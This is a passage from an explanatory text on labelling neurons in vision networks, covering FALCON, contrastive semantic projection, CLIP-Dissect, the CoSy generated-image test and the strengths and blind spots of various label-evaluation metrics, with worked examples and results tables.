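Kalibhat and colleagues report that only about 20% of single neurons met their criteria. A neuron must exceed a threshold on more than ten images, and the threshold is 16 standard deviations above the mean of the whole representation. For SimCLR, a self-supervised network, the threshold is 0.34. Since the representation has length 1, a neuron with that value accounts for $0.34^2 \approx 12\%$ of the squared length, compared with an average of about 0.05% across the 2,048 neurons.

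The proportion that qualifies varies widely between networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture. Among the self-supervised networks, it is 25.6% for BYOL, 21.9% for SimCLR and 6.0% for SwaV. For the supervised classifier, it is only 0.68%, or about 14 neurons. The 20% figure therefore reflects how concentrated the activations are, not how many neurons people could understand. When Kalibhat and colleagues looked at the images, they found that some neurons above the threshold had no obvious meaning, and a neuron below it may still have one.

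They then studied groups of neurons. In DINO, another self-supervised network, neuron 763 is active on both fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and neuron 1927 is active on both rockets and morel mushrooms. Images that strongly activate both neurons show morels, while those that strongly activate neurons 763 and 1007 together show coral reefs.

To find such groups, FALCON lists the neurons that activate above the threshold for each image and puts images with the same list together. It keeps a group of neurons if more than ten images share that list and the images' CLIP embeddings are similar enough on average. It then labels the group as if it were one neuron, using the overlap of the neurons' Grad-CAM maps, and takes as inactive images those on which every neuron in the group activates weakly.

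This produces clearer labels. However, "morel" describes what activates two neurons together, without describing what either one contributes to the rest of the network. The similarity filter can also favour confounders. If a group's images all contained cats, their CLIP similarity would be high even if the neurons responded only to the cartons.

### Tests of FALCON's descriptions

Kalibhat and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of a neuron's six highest-ranked words related to the active crops and not to the inactive images. Three workers rated each word. They judged 84.2% of all the words relevant, and 94.6% of the words ranked first. The first five words included 84.7% of the relevant ones, only slightly more than the 83% that five of the six chosen at random would include on average.

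In a second study, covering 115 neurons, crowdworkers chose FALCON's description as the best 86.4% of the time, MILAN's 13.5% and Network Dissection's 0.1%. The task suited FALCON because workers had to pick the description that fitted the active images and not the inactive ones, and only FALCON had used the inactive ones. The comparison also left out CLIP-Dissect.

FALCON did much worse in later tests. Kopf and colleagues found that images generated from its labels activated neurons in a supervised ResNet-18 about as often as random images did. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, its labels for the penultimate layer of a supervised ResNet-50 had an average activation rate of 46.3% on generated images, compared with 55.2% to 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. These tests may be somewhat unfair to FALCON. Fewer than 50 neurons met its original criteria in Kopf and colleagues' network, so they set the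 thresholds to zero and included neurons it would normally skip. With the original thresholds, though, FALCON would leave most of that network unlabelled, which limits its usefulness.

### Showing both sets to a vision-language model

Bouanani and colleagues use contrastive images for single neurons, without FALCON's limits on which neurons qualify. They pair each top-activating image with its own contrastive image. If $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation, $\mu$ its mean over the probing set and $I(x)$ the CLIP embedding of an image, scaled to length 1, the partner of active image $x_k^+$ is

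$$x_k^- = \arg\max_{x\,:\,a(x) < \mu}\ I(x_k^+) \cdot I(x)$$

Each active image is paired with the inactive image whose CLIP embedding is most similar, chosen from those that activate the neuron less than average. If CLIP notices cats in an active image, for example, the search will tend to pick an inactive image that also contains cats. Those are the cases in which the cats could distort the label. The search can also pick the same inactive image for several active ones, and Bouanani and colleagues suggest a more varied selection as future work.

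The pairs are first used to write candidate labels. A vision-language model receives a 3 by 3 grid of active images and a 3 by 3 grid of their partners. It is prompted to name three concepts, each up to four words long, that appear in every image of the first grid and in none of the second. For comparison, the model also writes candidates from the active images alone.

Bouanani and colleagues tested this on 200 sparse autoencoder features with several sizes of InternVL, an open vision-language model. On average, the 600 labels included 529 distinct labels with both grids and 390 with only the active images. Adding the inactive images also made the labels slightly longer, from 10.7 to 13.1 characters. One feature's active images showed women in varied settings, while the similar inactive images mostly showed men. The model produced labels for broad human activities with only the active images,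 but consistently produced labels about women with both grids.

More varied labels aren't necessarily more accurate, so Bouanani and colleagues also checked how well the labels predicted the features' activations. Labels from the contrastive prompt predicted them significantly better for all but one of the InternVL models. The largest gain, over 18%, came from one of the largest models, with 38 billion parameters.

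In the later labelling experiments, the scoring rules selected about 30% more of the added candidates when the model had been given both active images and similar inactive ones. For one feature, where animals were probably a confounder, the label changed from "animals in snow" to "snow-covered ground", and the images generated from it went from 73% to 93% of the feature's highest activation.

### Subtracting the shared direction

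The second use of the pairs is in the scoring. Contrastive Semantic Projection, or CSP, takes the embedding of each active image and subtracts some of what it shares with its partner:

$$v_k = I(x_k^+) - \gamma\,\big(I(x_k^+) \cdot I(x_k^-)\big)\,I(x_k^-)$$

The strength $\gamma$ ranges from 0, which subtracts nothing, to 1, which removes the partner's direction completely. The dot product keeps the subtraction small when the two images have little in common.

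In the linear model, a cat in a carton has the embedding $0.6\,\mathbf{c} + 0.8\,\mathbf{f}$, where $\mathbf{c}$ is the carton direction and $\mathbf{f}$ the cat direction. Suppose its partner shows only the cat and has the embedding $\mathbf{f}$. The dot product is 0.8, so at $\gamma = 0.5$

$$v = 0.6\,\mathbf{c} + 0.8\,\mathbf{f} - 0.5 \times 0.8\,\mathbf{f} = 0.6\,\mathbf{c} + 0.4\,\mathbf{f}$$

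"Carton" now scores 0.6 and "cat" 0.4, so the label becomes "carton". Any $\gamma$ above 0.25 is enough to reverse the order.

A longer candidate list needs a stronger subtraction. If the list contains "cat in a carton", with an embedding halfway between the two directions, that text gets the highest score, $(0.6 + 0.4)/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The plain word "carton" scores higher only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.69.

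The partner doesn't have to be a perfect match. Suppose the nearest inactive image shows a cat on a sofa and has the embedding $0.8\,\mathbf{f} + 0.6\,\mathbf{g}$, where $\mathbf{g}$ is a sofa direction at right angles to the others. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the result is about $0.6\,\mathbf{c} + 0.54\,\mathbf{f} - 0.19\,\mathbf{g}$. "Carton" still scores highest, though narrowly, and "sofa" gets a negative score.

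CSP then adds up the results from all the pairs, giving more weight to images that activate the neuron strongly, and scores each text $t$ against the total:

$$\vartheta = \sum_k a(x_k^+)\, v_k \qquad\qquad \text{score}(t) = \vartheta \cdot T(t)$$

Without the weights and the subtraction, this is SemanticLens's averaging of image embeddings.

CSP can also correctly label a neuron that does respond to cats. The neuron's top-activating images may be the same photographs of cats in cartons, but a photograph of a cat alone also activates it, so that photograph can't serve as an inactive partner. The nearest inactive images are more likely to show empty cartons, and subtracting the carton direction leaves "cat" as the top label. CSP can therefore give different labels to two neurons with identical top images, which a method that looks only at those images can't do.

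### Results on four models

Bouanani and colleagues compared CSP with SemanticLens, CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations, a method that fits a neuron's activations over the whole probing set. They labelled 200 units in each of four models, using 30 image pairs per unit. All methods chose labels from the ImageNet-21k class names. Two models were ResNets trained on ImageNet, and two were sparse autoencoders on a layer of CLIP's image encoder, one trained with a standard sparsity penalty and the other (Top-K) with a fixed limit on the number of active features. The table shows the average activation on images generated from the labels, as a percentage of each unit's highest activation on the probing set.

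| Method | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | Autoencoder, Top-K | Autoencoder, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.3 | 28.2 | 50.4 | 29.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 36.2 | 31.1 | 53.2 | 33.4 |
| Linear Explanations | 34.6 | 31.0 | 53.7 | 29.2 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 37.4 | 31.2 | 57.3 | 32.3 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 37.1 | 34.4 | 57.2 | 34.7 |

At full strength, CSP beats the three earlier methods on every model. Averaged over the models and three versions of the candidate list, its relative gain is 14.0% over SemanticLens, 6.0% over CLIP-Dissect and 10.6% over Linear Explanations. With only the class names as candidates, the gains average about 5.2, 2.4 and 3.8 percentage points, respectively. On ResNet-101 and the standard autoencoder, CSP leads CLIP-Dissect by little more than a percentage point, which is less than the standard error of either method's average. But in a paired test that compares the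 methods unit by unit across all four models, CSP's advantage over each earlier method is significant ($p < 0.0001$).

Linear Explanations still scores best on correlation with a neuron's activations over their full range. With the class names alone, it averages 27.6%, compared with 24.2% for CSP at full strength. Bouanani and colleagues point out that the method is trained on something close to this measure. CSP uses only the top images and their partners, so it isn't surprising that its labels predict the middle of the range less well.

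The choice of units limits how far the results generalise. The 200 units in each model were those with the highest average activation, so they provide little evidence about rarely active units. Two of the four models also came from CLIP itself, and CLIP-based scoring may describe their features unusually well.

### How much of the gain comes from the contrast

Bouanani and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On ResNet-50, activation on the generated images rose at every step, from 28.2% to 34.4%. On the Top-K autoencoder, it rose from 50.4% to a peak of 58.4% at $\gamma = 0.9$, then fell to 57.2% at $\gamma = 1$.

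On the autoencoder, more than a quarter of that rise comes in the first step, from $\gamma = 0$ to $0.1$. The weighting by activation may explain part of this jump, because the figures given for $\gamma = 0$ are identical to SemanticLens's and may not include the weights. ResNet-50 shows no such jump, so its gain seems to come from the subtraction.

Two simpler ways of using the same pairs helped less than CSP. The first scores each text against the average active embedding and subtracts its score against the average contrastive embedding. Bouanani and colleagues describe this as a soft version of FALCON, since it penalises shared words instead of deleting them. It reached 29.6% on ResNet-50 and 53.4% on the autoencoder. The second subtracts one average embedding from the other before scoring, and it did slightly worse.

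The sofa example suggests a reason. Full subtraction gives $0.6\,\mathbf{c} - 0.6\,\mathbf{g}$, in which the sofa counts as much as the carton, with the opposite sign. A text could then score well for being unlike a sofa. CSP at full strength gives the sofa a weight of only −0.38, because it scales the subtraction by how similar the two images are.

These comparisons lack a control that uses randomly chosen inactive images. CLIP's image embeddings all point in broadly similar directions, so subtracting even an unrelated image's embedding would remove some of what they all share, and this might already penalise vague labels. The control would show how much of the gain depends on using similar images.

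### When the subtraction removes part of the answer

One feature of the Top-K autoencoder responds to elephants, and the methods that use only active images label it correctly. At full strength, CSP labels it "elephant tree", a plant. The contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat, so the subtraction removed what elephants share with them. A plant with "elephant" in its name then scored highest. Bouanani and colleagues call this over-projection.

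The linear model can reproduce the error with invented numbers. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be a direction for animals, $\mathbf{e}$ one for traits specific to elephants, and $\mathbf{p}$ one for plants. The photograph and the word "elephant" both have the embedding $0.8\,\mathbf{a} + 0.6\,\mathbf{e}$, the contrastive image has the embedding $\mathbf{a}$, and "elephant tree" has the embedding $0.8\,\mathbf{e} + 0.6\,\mathbf{p}$.

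| γ | What remains of the photograph | "Elephant" | "Elephant tree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.8\,\mathbf{a} + 0.6\,\mathbf{e}$ | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | $0.4\,\mathbf{a} + 0.6\,\mathbf{e}$ | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 1 | $0.6\,\mathbf{e}$ | 0.36 | 0.48 |

In the real case, too, halving the strength fixed the problem, and CSP chose "African elephant".

The formula treats everything the two images share as a confounder, but some of it may be part of what the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron is active only when a cat and a carton appear together. In the linear model, the photograph of both is more similar to one of a cat alone (0.8) than to one of a carton alone (0.6), so its inactive partner shows a cat. Full subtraction then wrongly gives the label "carton". Bouanani and colleagues list this case among the method's limitations.

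Checking a wider range of inactive images would help here. If some of them show cartons without cats, "carton" can't fully describe what activates the neuron. CSP doesn't check this because it compares each active image with only one inactive image.

### The melanoma study

Bouanani and colleagues also applied CSP to a model for detecting melanoma, a form of skin cancer. They labelled 64 sparse autoencoder features with 16 image pairs each, drawn from a dataset of about 25,000 magnified photographs of skin lesions. They didn't have a suitable image generator, so the table gives the average correlation, in per cent, between the features' activations and a dermatology model's scores for their labels. Each column shows the results for one of three candidate lists.

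| Method | Eight diagnoses | Plus labels from active images | Plus labels from both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| SemanticLens | 18.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Linear Explanations | 14.0 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 16.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 12.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |

Full projection performed worst on the eight diagnoses. The active and contrastive images had an average similarity of 0.96, presumably because they are all close-ups of skin. For a pair with that similarity, full projection leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$, containing only what differs between the two photographs. That difference could be a sign of disease or a change in lighting. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the vector still has a shared component of length 0.48, which keeps the label tied to the main content of the image.

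CSP at half strength has the best score in the table, but its 2.4-point lead over CLIP-Dissect is weak evidence because each method has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Subtraction didn't help at any strength tested when the only candidate labels were the eight diagnoses. Contrast may help only when the candidates can express fine distinctions. For one feature whose active images consistently contain hair, the label changed from "hair shafts present" to "dense scalp hairs" when the candidates included labels written from both sets.

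Adding those labels raised the correlation by an average of 35.4% in relative terms, but the gains varied widely. Full-strength CSP improved by 77% from a very low start, while CLIP-Dissect, which started highest, improved by only 6%.

The best strength evidently depends on the images. It was close to 1 for natural photographs and about half that for skin lesions with the longer lists. Bouanani and colleagues don't settle how to choose it, but suggest calibrating it on held-out data. A user could also run CSP at several strengths and treat a change in the label, such as from "elephant" to "elephant tree", as a warning.

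### Contrast and masking

Comparing active images with similar inactive ones can remove confounders that a mask would keep, such as a cat inside a carton or an imaging technique that affects the whole picture. It also suits vision transformers, whose activation maps are less reliable, and lets CLIP process complete photographs.

Subtracting an inactive image removes a confounder only if that image also contains it. Suppose a neuron responds to cartons, and every cat in the probing set is in or beside one. The nearest inactive image might show a dog on a rug, and subtracting its embedding would leave most of the cat direction. A mask can hide a cat beside the carton without a second image. Cropping also helps when the carton is small, since it may otherwise affect CLIP's embedding less than the other differences between the two images do.

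Masking and subtraction can also miss different parts of what a neuron responds to. Hernandez and colleagues describe a scene neuron that is active on grass only near animals. Masking leads to the label "grass". The nearest inactive image is likely to be a field without animals, so strong subtraction would remove the grass and leave "animals". Comparing the two labels could reveal that the neuron needs both.

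FALCON uses crops and contrastive images together, but Kalibhat and colleagues didn't test it with either one removed, so we can't tell from their results what each contributes. Bouanani and colleagues tested contrast without masking or cropping. Separating the effects would require testing one method with whole photographs alone, with crops, with contrast, and with both, while keeping the candidates and scoring rule the same. Combining crops and contrast is difficult because an inactive image has no active region to crop. FALCON leaves these images whole, so it compares, for example, a close-up of a carton with entire rooms.

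## Testing whether a label is right

Masks, crops and contrastive images lower the risk that a confounder ends up in a neuron's label, but the label can still be wrong. Labels are hard to check because nobody knows the correct ones for hidden neurons. Researchers either check labels for the few neurons whose function they think they know, or measure how well a label fits a neuron's behaviour.

### Neurons with a known class name

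CLIP-Dissect's accuracy figures come from a test on final-layer neurons, whose class names serve as the correct labels. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated this test on an ImageNet ResNet-50 in *MICLIP*. With the class names as the candidate list, CLIP-Dissect labelled 95.6% of the neurons correctly, compared with 99.4% for a simple baseline based on activation values and 100% for their own method, MICLIP. With scores this high, the test can barely distinguish between good methods.

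MICLIP also has an advantage here. It trains a linear map from a layer's activations into CLIP's embedding space, with the input image and the name of the network's predicted class as targets. In the final layer, the predicted class is that of the most active neuron, so the training data nearly contain the correct labels.

A class name also describes only what the neuron was meant to detect, which may differ from what it learned to detect. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-lesion classifier on photographs in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, appeared with a colourful patch. The network then recognised 100% of benign lesions with a patch but only 4% of those without. The class-name test would accept "benign" as the output neuron's label, although "colourful patch" better describes what the network detects.

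Oikarinen and colleagues say that final-layer neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones. For hidden neurons, some researchers judge labels against descriptions written by people. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this assumes each neuron has a single correct description, which many don't. A neuron may respond to several things, or to a graphical pattern with no name.

### Ratings of the top images

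The most common test of a hidden neuron's label is to show people the images that activate the neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits. If the top ten images all show a cat in a carton, a careful rater will approve "cat", even though the neuron may be responding to the carton. Kopf and colleagues point out that the top images also come from the extreme end of the neuron's activation range and may not represent its usual behaviour.

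People still use this test partly because it needs only ten images per neuron, whereas a fuller test also needs judgements on images that don't activate the neuron. In a set of 50,000 photographs with 50 cartons, a rater would answer "no" 999 times in 1,000, and a small share of careless "yes" answers could outnumber the cartons. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest showing raters a larger share of the images that activate the neuron and then correcting for the imbalance. If raters see all of those images but only one in a hundred of the others, each of the others they see has to count a hundred times. In 2025 Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a measure they considered reliable.

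### Recall and precision

Suppose someone does check the carton neuron on a whole set of 10,000 images, 100 of which show cartons.

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Carton in the image | 90 | 10 |
| No carton in the image | 300 | 9,600 |

Recall is the share of carton images that activate the neuron, 90/100 = 90%. Precision is the share of activations that come from carton images, 90/390 ≈ 23%. The label "carton" is therefore good for predicting that the neuron will activate when the network receives a carton image, but poor for inferring what the network has received when the neuron is active, because 77% of the activations come from other images.

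Which figure is called recall and which is called precision depends on what counts as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it, so by their definitions this neuron has a recall of 23% and a precision of 90%.

A label can do well on ratings of top images and badly on tests with generated images, or the reverse, because the two methods check different things. The ratings give evidence only about precision, and only at the highest activations. The ten images that activate a neuron most could all show cartons even though most of the 390 images that activate it don't. Tests with generated images give evidence about recall, since they measure how often pictures of the named thing activate the neuron.

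Two measures combine recall and precision. The IoU is 90/400 = 22.5%, and the F1 score, their harmonic mean, is about 37%. Plain accuracy is much less useful because the neuron is usually inactive. "Carton" correctly predicts the neuron's state on 9,690 of the 10,000 images, or 96.9%, but a label that fits no image would score 96.1%.

### An error margin for each label

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measures how often the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier are active on images that don't fit their labels. The labels came from automated reasoning over about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, not from CLIP, but the same test would work for a CLIP label.

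The researchers used the labels as search terms to collect photographs from Google Images. For each neuron, they recorded the share of images matching its label that activated it at all. They also recorded the share of non-matching images that activated it above several fractions of its maximum activation, and they call this second figure the error margin.

| Label and neuron | Fitting images, any activity | Other images, any activity | Other images, above 20% | Other images, above 40% |
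|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet, 62 | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Central reservation, 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% |
| Skyscraper, 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% | 1.0% |
| Skyscraper, 22, 26, 54 and 63 together | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Neuron 43 is active on nearly every image of a road with a central reservation, but also on 85% of the images without one, so weak activity in this neuron is poor evidence of a central reservation. A higher threshold removes most of these false alarms, though it can also remove true detections. Requiring four skyscraper neurons to be active together has a similar effect. Dalal and colleagues consider this natural if the network spreads information over groups of neurons.

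They then checked the margins on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, after crowdworkers had filled in missing annotations. In 72 of 132 comparisons, the false-alarm rate was significantly lower on these photographs than on the Google images, which they take as confirmation. But some margins didn't hold. For "buffet", the rate above the 20% threshold was 25.8% on ADE20K, about twice the margin. For "central reservation", the rate above the 60% threshold was also slightly higher on ADE20K, though they count that comparison as confirmed.

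The buffet margin, if it holds, means that at most about 12.4% of images without a buffet activate the neuron above the 20% threshold. Dalal and colleagues interpret it to mean that at most about 12.4% of detections above that threshold are wrong, but that share can be much higher when buffets are rare. If one photograph in 100 shows a buffet, 10,000 photographs include 9,900 without one, and 12.4% of those, about 1,225, activate the neuron. Even if all 100 buffets activate it too, 1,225 of the 1,325 detections, or 92%, are wrong.

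### Correlation with a model's scores

Recall and precision need a threshold that separates active from inactive. Correlation does without one. A model, or a person, gives every image $i$ a score $c_i$ for how well the label fits, and the test compares these scores with the neuron's activations $q_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (q_i - \bar{q})(c_i - \bar{c})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (q_i - \bar{q})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}}$$

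The result is 1 if the activations rise in exact proportion to the scores, 0 if the two have no linear relation, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. An image lowers the result if it fits the label but doesn't activate the neuron, or activates the neuron but doesn't fit the label. The test should use different images from those used to choose the label, since a label can fit those by chance.

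Correlation still can't separate things that always occur together in the test images, because even a perfect scorer gives both words the same scores.

The choice of images can also make an overly broad label look better than it should. To save computing, some studies of language models score a label on only a small sample of inputs, half drawn from those that activate the neuron most and half chosen at random. Such a sample contains few inputs that fit the label but don't activate the neuron, which are the ones that would show the label is too broad.

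### CLIP as its own grader

A correlation test is only as reliable as the model that supplies the scores. If CLIP is used both to choose a label and to test it, the same mistake that led to a wrong label can also give that label a high score.

In a hypothetical set of six images, two show cartons printed with the word "bananas", one shows real bananas and three show neither. A neuron that responds to the cartons has the value 10 on those two images and 0 on the rest. CLIP responds to the printed word, so it scores "banana" at 0.28 on both cartons, 0.30 on the fruit and 0.15 on the others. The correlation between the neuron's activations and CLIP's scores is 0.64, which appears to support the label "banana". If CLIP's scores are replaced with a person's marks of which images show real bananas, the correlation is −0.32.

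*MICLIP* includes a milder case. Shi and colleagues train their method with the CLIP model ViT-B/16, then use the same model's text encoder to measure how close each label is to the true class name. With 20,000 common words as candidates, MICLIP scores 0.81 on ResNet-50 and CLIP-Dissect scores 0.79. MICLIP also scores higher, 0.58 to 0.53, when closeness is measured with Mpnet, which is not a CLIP model, so its lead doesn't depend on using CLIP to score the labels.

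A grader from outside the CLIP family is also a better check on labels for hidden neurons. It could be a detector trained on images with outlined objects, or human annotations where they exist.

### CoSy

With generated images, researchers can test labels for which nobody has collected photographs. Kopf and colleagues turned this idea into a standard three-step procedure called CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis.

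1. A text-to-image model generates a set of images from the label.
2. The generated images pass through the network, and so does a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation set of the data the network was trained on. Averaging each activation map gives one number per image. Call the numbers for the control images $A_0$ and those for the generated images $A_1$.
3. Two scores compare the two sets of numbers.

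One score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It equals the share of all pairs, each made of a control image and a generated image, in which the generated image activates the neuron more:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|} \sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

A label that has nothing to do with the neuron should get about 0.5, and a perfect separation gives 1. The other score, the mean activation difference or MAD, is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations $s_0$ of the control values:

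$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar{A}_1 - \bar{A}_0}{s_0}$$

If the control images have the values 0, 1, 2 and 5, and two generated images have 4 and 6, the generated image has the higher value in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. The control values average 2, with a standard deviation of about 2.16, and the generated values average 5, so the MAD is about 1.39. Raising the 6 to 12 would leave the AUC unchanged but increase the MAD to about 2.78. The AUC therefore measures how reliably the label's images activate the neuron more than the control images do, while the MAD also depends on how much more.

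Kopf and colleagues checked the procedure on final-layer neurons of four ImageNet classifiers. The true class names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly chosen class names. The networks also responded similarly to generated images and natural photographs of the same class, with slightly higher activations for the generated images.

They then compared labelling methods on 50 randomly chosen neurons in the second-to-last layer of six networks. One method, INVERT, needs human-labelled images and chooses the concept whose images the neuron best separates from the rest.

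| Network and training data | AUC: MILAN | AUC: CLIP-Dissect | AUC: INVERT | MAD: MILAN | MAD: CLIP-Dissect | MAD: INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.08 | 4.98 | 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 4.59 | 2.70 |
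| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 2.52 | 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 3.73 | 3.54 |

CLIP-Dissect and INVERT both do well, and which one ranks higher depends on the metric. INVERT has the higher AUC in four networks, but it chooses its labels by maximising AUC, and Kopf and colleagues say this may favour it. CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD in five networks. Its candidate list included the class names of each dataset, which probably helps in a layer so close to the output.

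MILAN's labels do little better than chance. This may be partly due to the image generator, because MILAN produces labels such as "similar patterns" and "nothing", which are hard to draw. Scores are also lower in the earlier layers of ResNet-18 for every method tested. A low score there could mean that the label is wrong or that the generator can't isolate a simple edge or texture.

### What the generated pictures contain

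CoSy can expose an ordinary confounder. If the carton neuron is labelled "cat", the generator will mostly draw cats on sofas and lawns, the neuron will stay inactive, and the AUC will be near 0.5. CoSy fails to expose the confounder when the generator draws the real cause along with what the label describes.

A neuron that responds to snow can get a high AUC with the wrong label "skier". If 80% of the generated skier images contain snow and activate the neuron more than any control image, and the other 20% do no better than chance, the AUC is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. That is close to CLIP-Dissect's averages in the table, although the neuron doesn't respond to skiers. Prompts that put the skier on grass or in a studio would reveal the error.

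Kopf and colleagues' choice of generator doesn't guard against this. They tried two text-to-image models with five prompts each and used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures were to natural photographs of the same class. They chose the combination with the highest similarity, which used Stable Diffusion XL. A picture with the usual background would probably score well on that measure. Close-up prompts worked best for object photographs, which may help, since a close-up shows less of the surroundings.

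Using CLIP for this choice is also slightly circular, because Stable Diffusion XL encodes its prompts with CLIP-type text encoders. A word that CLIP encodes badly could therefore cause errors in both the labelling method and the test.

The test can also give a high score to a label that is too narrow. Pictures generated from "cat in a carton" contain cartons, so they activate the carton neuron and the label scores well. Empty cartons in the control set also activate the neuron, which is evidence against the label, but they barely affect the score. If 50 of 50,000 control photographs show empty cartons, they can lower the AUC by at most 0.001. Oikarinen and colleagues trace this to how such tests define negative examples, which include every image that wasn't generated from the label, even if it contains the concept.

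### Sanity checks for the tests

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which measures miss overly broad or narrow labels. They took neurons with reasonably well-established labels and altered those labels in two ways. The missing-labels test makes a label too narrow by marking the concept as absent from a random half of the images that contain it. The extra-labels test makes it too broad by marking the concept as present in random other images. A sound measure should give the altered label a lower score. WPMI was borderline on the extra-labels test.

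They ran both tests on vision and language models and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Score falls when labels are missing | Score falls when there are extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active images that fit the label | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% |
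| MAD, as in CoSy | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, even sampling | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half from the most active inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Ratings of top images essentially measure the quantity in the first row. Extra labels never lower it, because the active images fit a broader label just as well, so it can't detect when a label is too broad. Both of CoSy's scores often fail to detect when a label is too narrow. Five of the 18 measures tested detect both errors, including correlation, IoU and the F1 score.

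Tests on simulated neurons showed that many measures fail when a concept is rare. Nearly all the measures' scores respond to the change when the concept appears in more than a tenth of the images, but scores such as accuracy hardly move when it is rare, because the many images without the concept dominate the result. This matters especially for sparse autoencoder features, which are trained to be active only rarely.

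One remedy is to combine two easy tests into an F1 score. If raters find cartons in 23% of a neuron's active images, and 90% of generated carton pictures activate the neuron, the score is $2 \times 0.23 \times 0.90 / (0.23 + 0.90) \approx 0.37$. The raters have to see a sample of all the active images, not just the top ten.

Oikarinen and colleagues present the two tests as a minimum that a measure must pass, not as proof that it is reliable.

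### Neurons with several unrelated concepts

Some neurons have no single right label. If a neuron responds to both cartons and violins, "carton" is too narrow by the missing-labels test. CoSy would still give that label a high score, because generated images of cartons activate the neuron. Raters would notice the violins only if some appeared among the top images.

Oikarinen and Weng's Linear Explanations (2024) describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For example, an explanation might predict an activation of 8 for an image of a carton, 5 for a violin and 0 for an image with neither. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so omitting violins from the explanation lowers the score.

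Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found many such mixtures in CLIP's own image encoder. They represent a neuron's effect on CLIP's output as a direction $r$ in the embedding space that images and texts share. An algorithm then approximates this direction as a sum of a small number of text embeddings from a large pool:

$$r \approx \sum_j \gamma_j\, T(t_j)$$

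The weights $\gamma_j$ can be negative. For one neuron, the strongest descriptions include a stretch limousine and a pinstriped suit, and the strongest single words include "motorhome" and "yacht". The label "vehicle" would cover three of these but not the suit.

Gandelsman and colleagues also used these mixtures of concepts to fool CLIP. If one neuron is tied to both ships and cars, an image containing concepts related to ships can push CLIP towards cars. They generated many such images, which misled CLIP at a significant rate. This is good evidence that the unrelated concepts listed for a neuron do affect CLIP's output.

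### Neurons activated by an absence

A neuron can also encode the absence of a concept, which according to Hesse and colleagues means that adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron with a positive connection from a carton detector and a negative connection from a cat detector is active on cartons without cats. Its top images show empty cartons, so the label "carton" fits them all but omits the effect of cats.

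To see how common this is, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 most activating images for each neuron in the final layer before the classifier. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the neuron's activation again. The patches were either random or came from image regions that activate the neuron most or least. The table gives the average activation.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch | Most-activating patch |
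|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG-19, an older convolutional classifier, pasting in a random patch lowers the average by 10%, while pasting in a least-activating patch lowers it by 68%. Pasting alone can't explain most of the larger drop, so the least-activating patches must contain something that suppresses the neuron.

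Hesse and colleagues found neurons in ResNet-50 that respond to one dog breed and are suppressed by features of a similar breed. For example, Leonberger features suppress a Border Collie neuron. This would help the network tell the breeds apart. They showed only a few cases, so the share of neurons that work this way is unclear.

The usual label tests don't reveal what suppresses a neuron. Raters see images without the suppressing object, and if cats suppress a carton neuron, a generator given the word "carton" may draw few cats. Similar images on which the neuron is inactive are more useful, because the suppressing object should appear in them repeatedly.

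### Effects on the output

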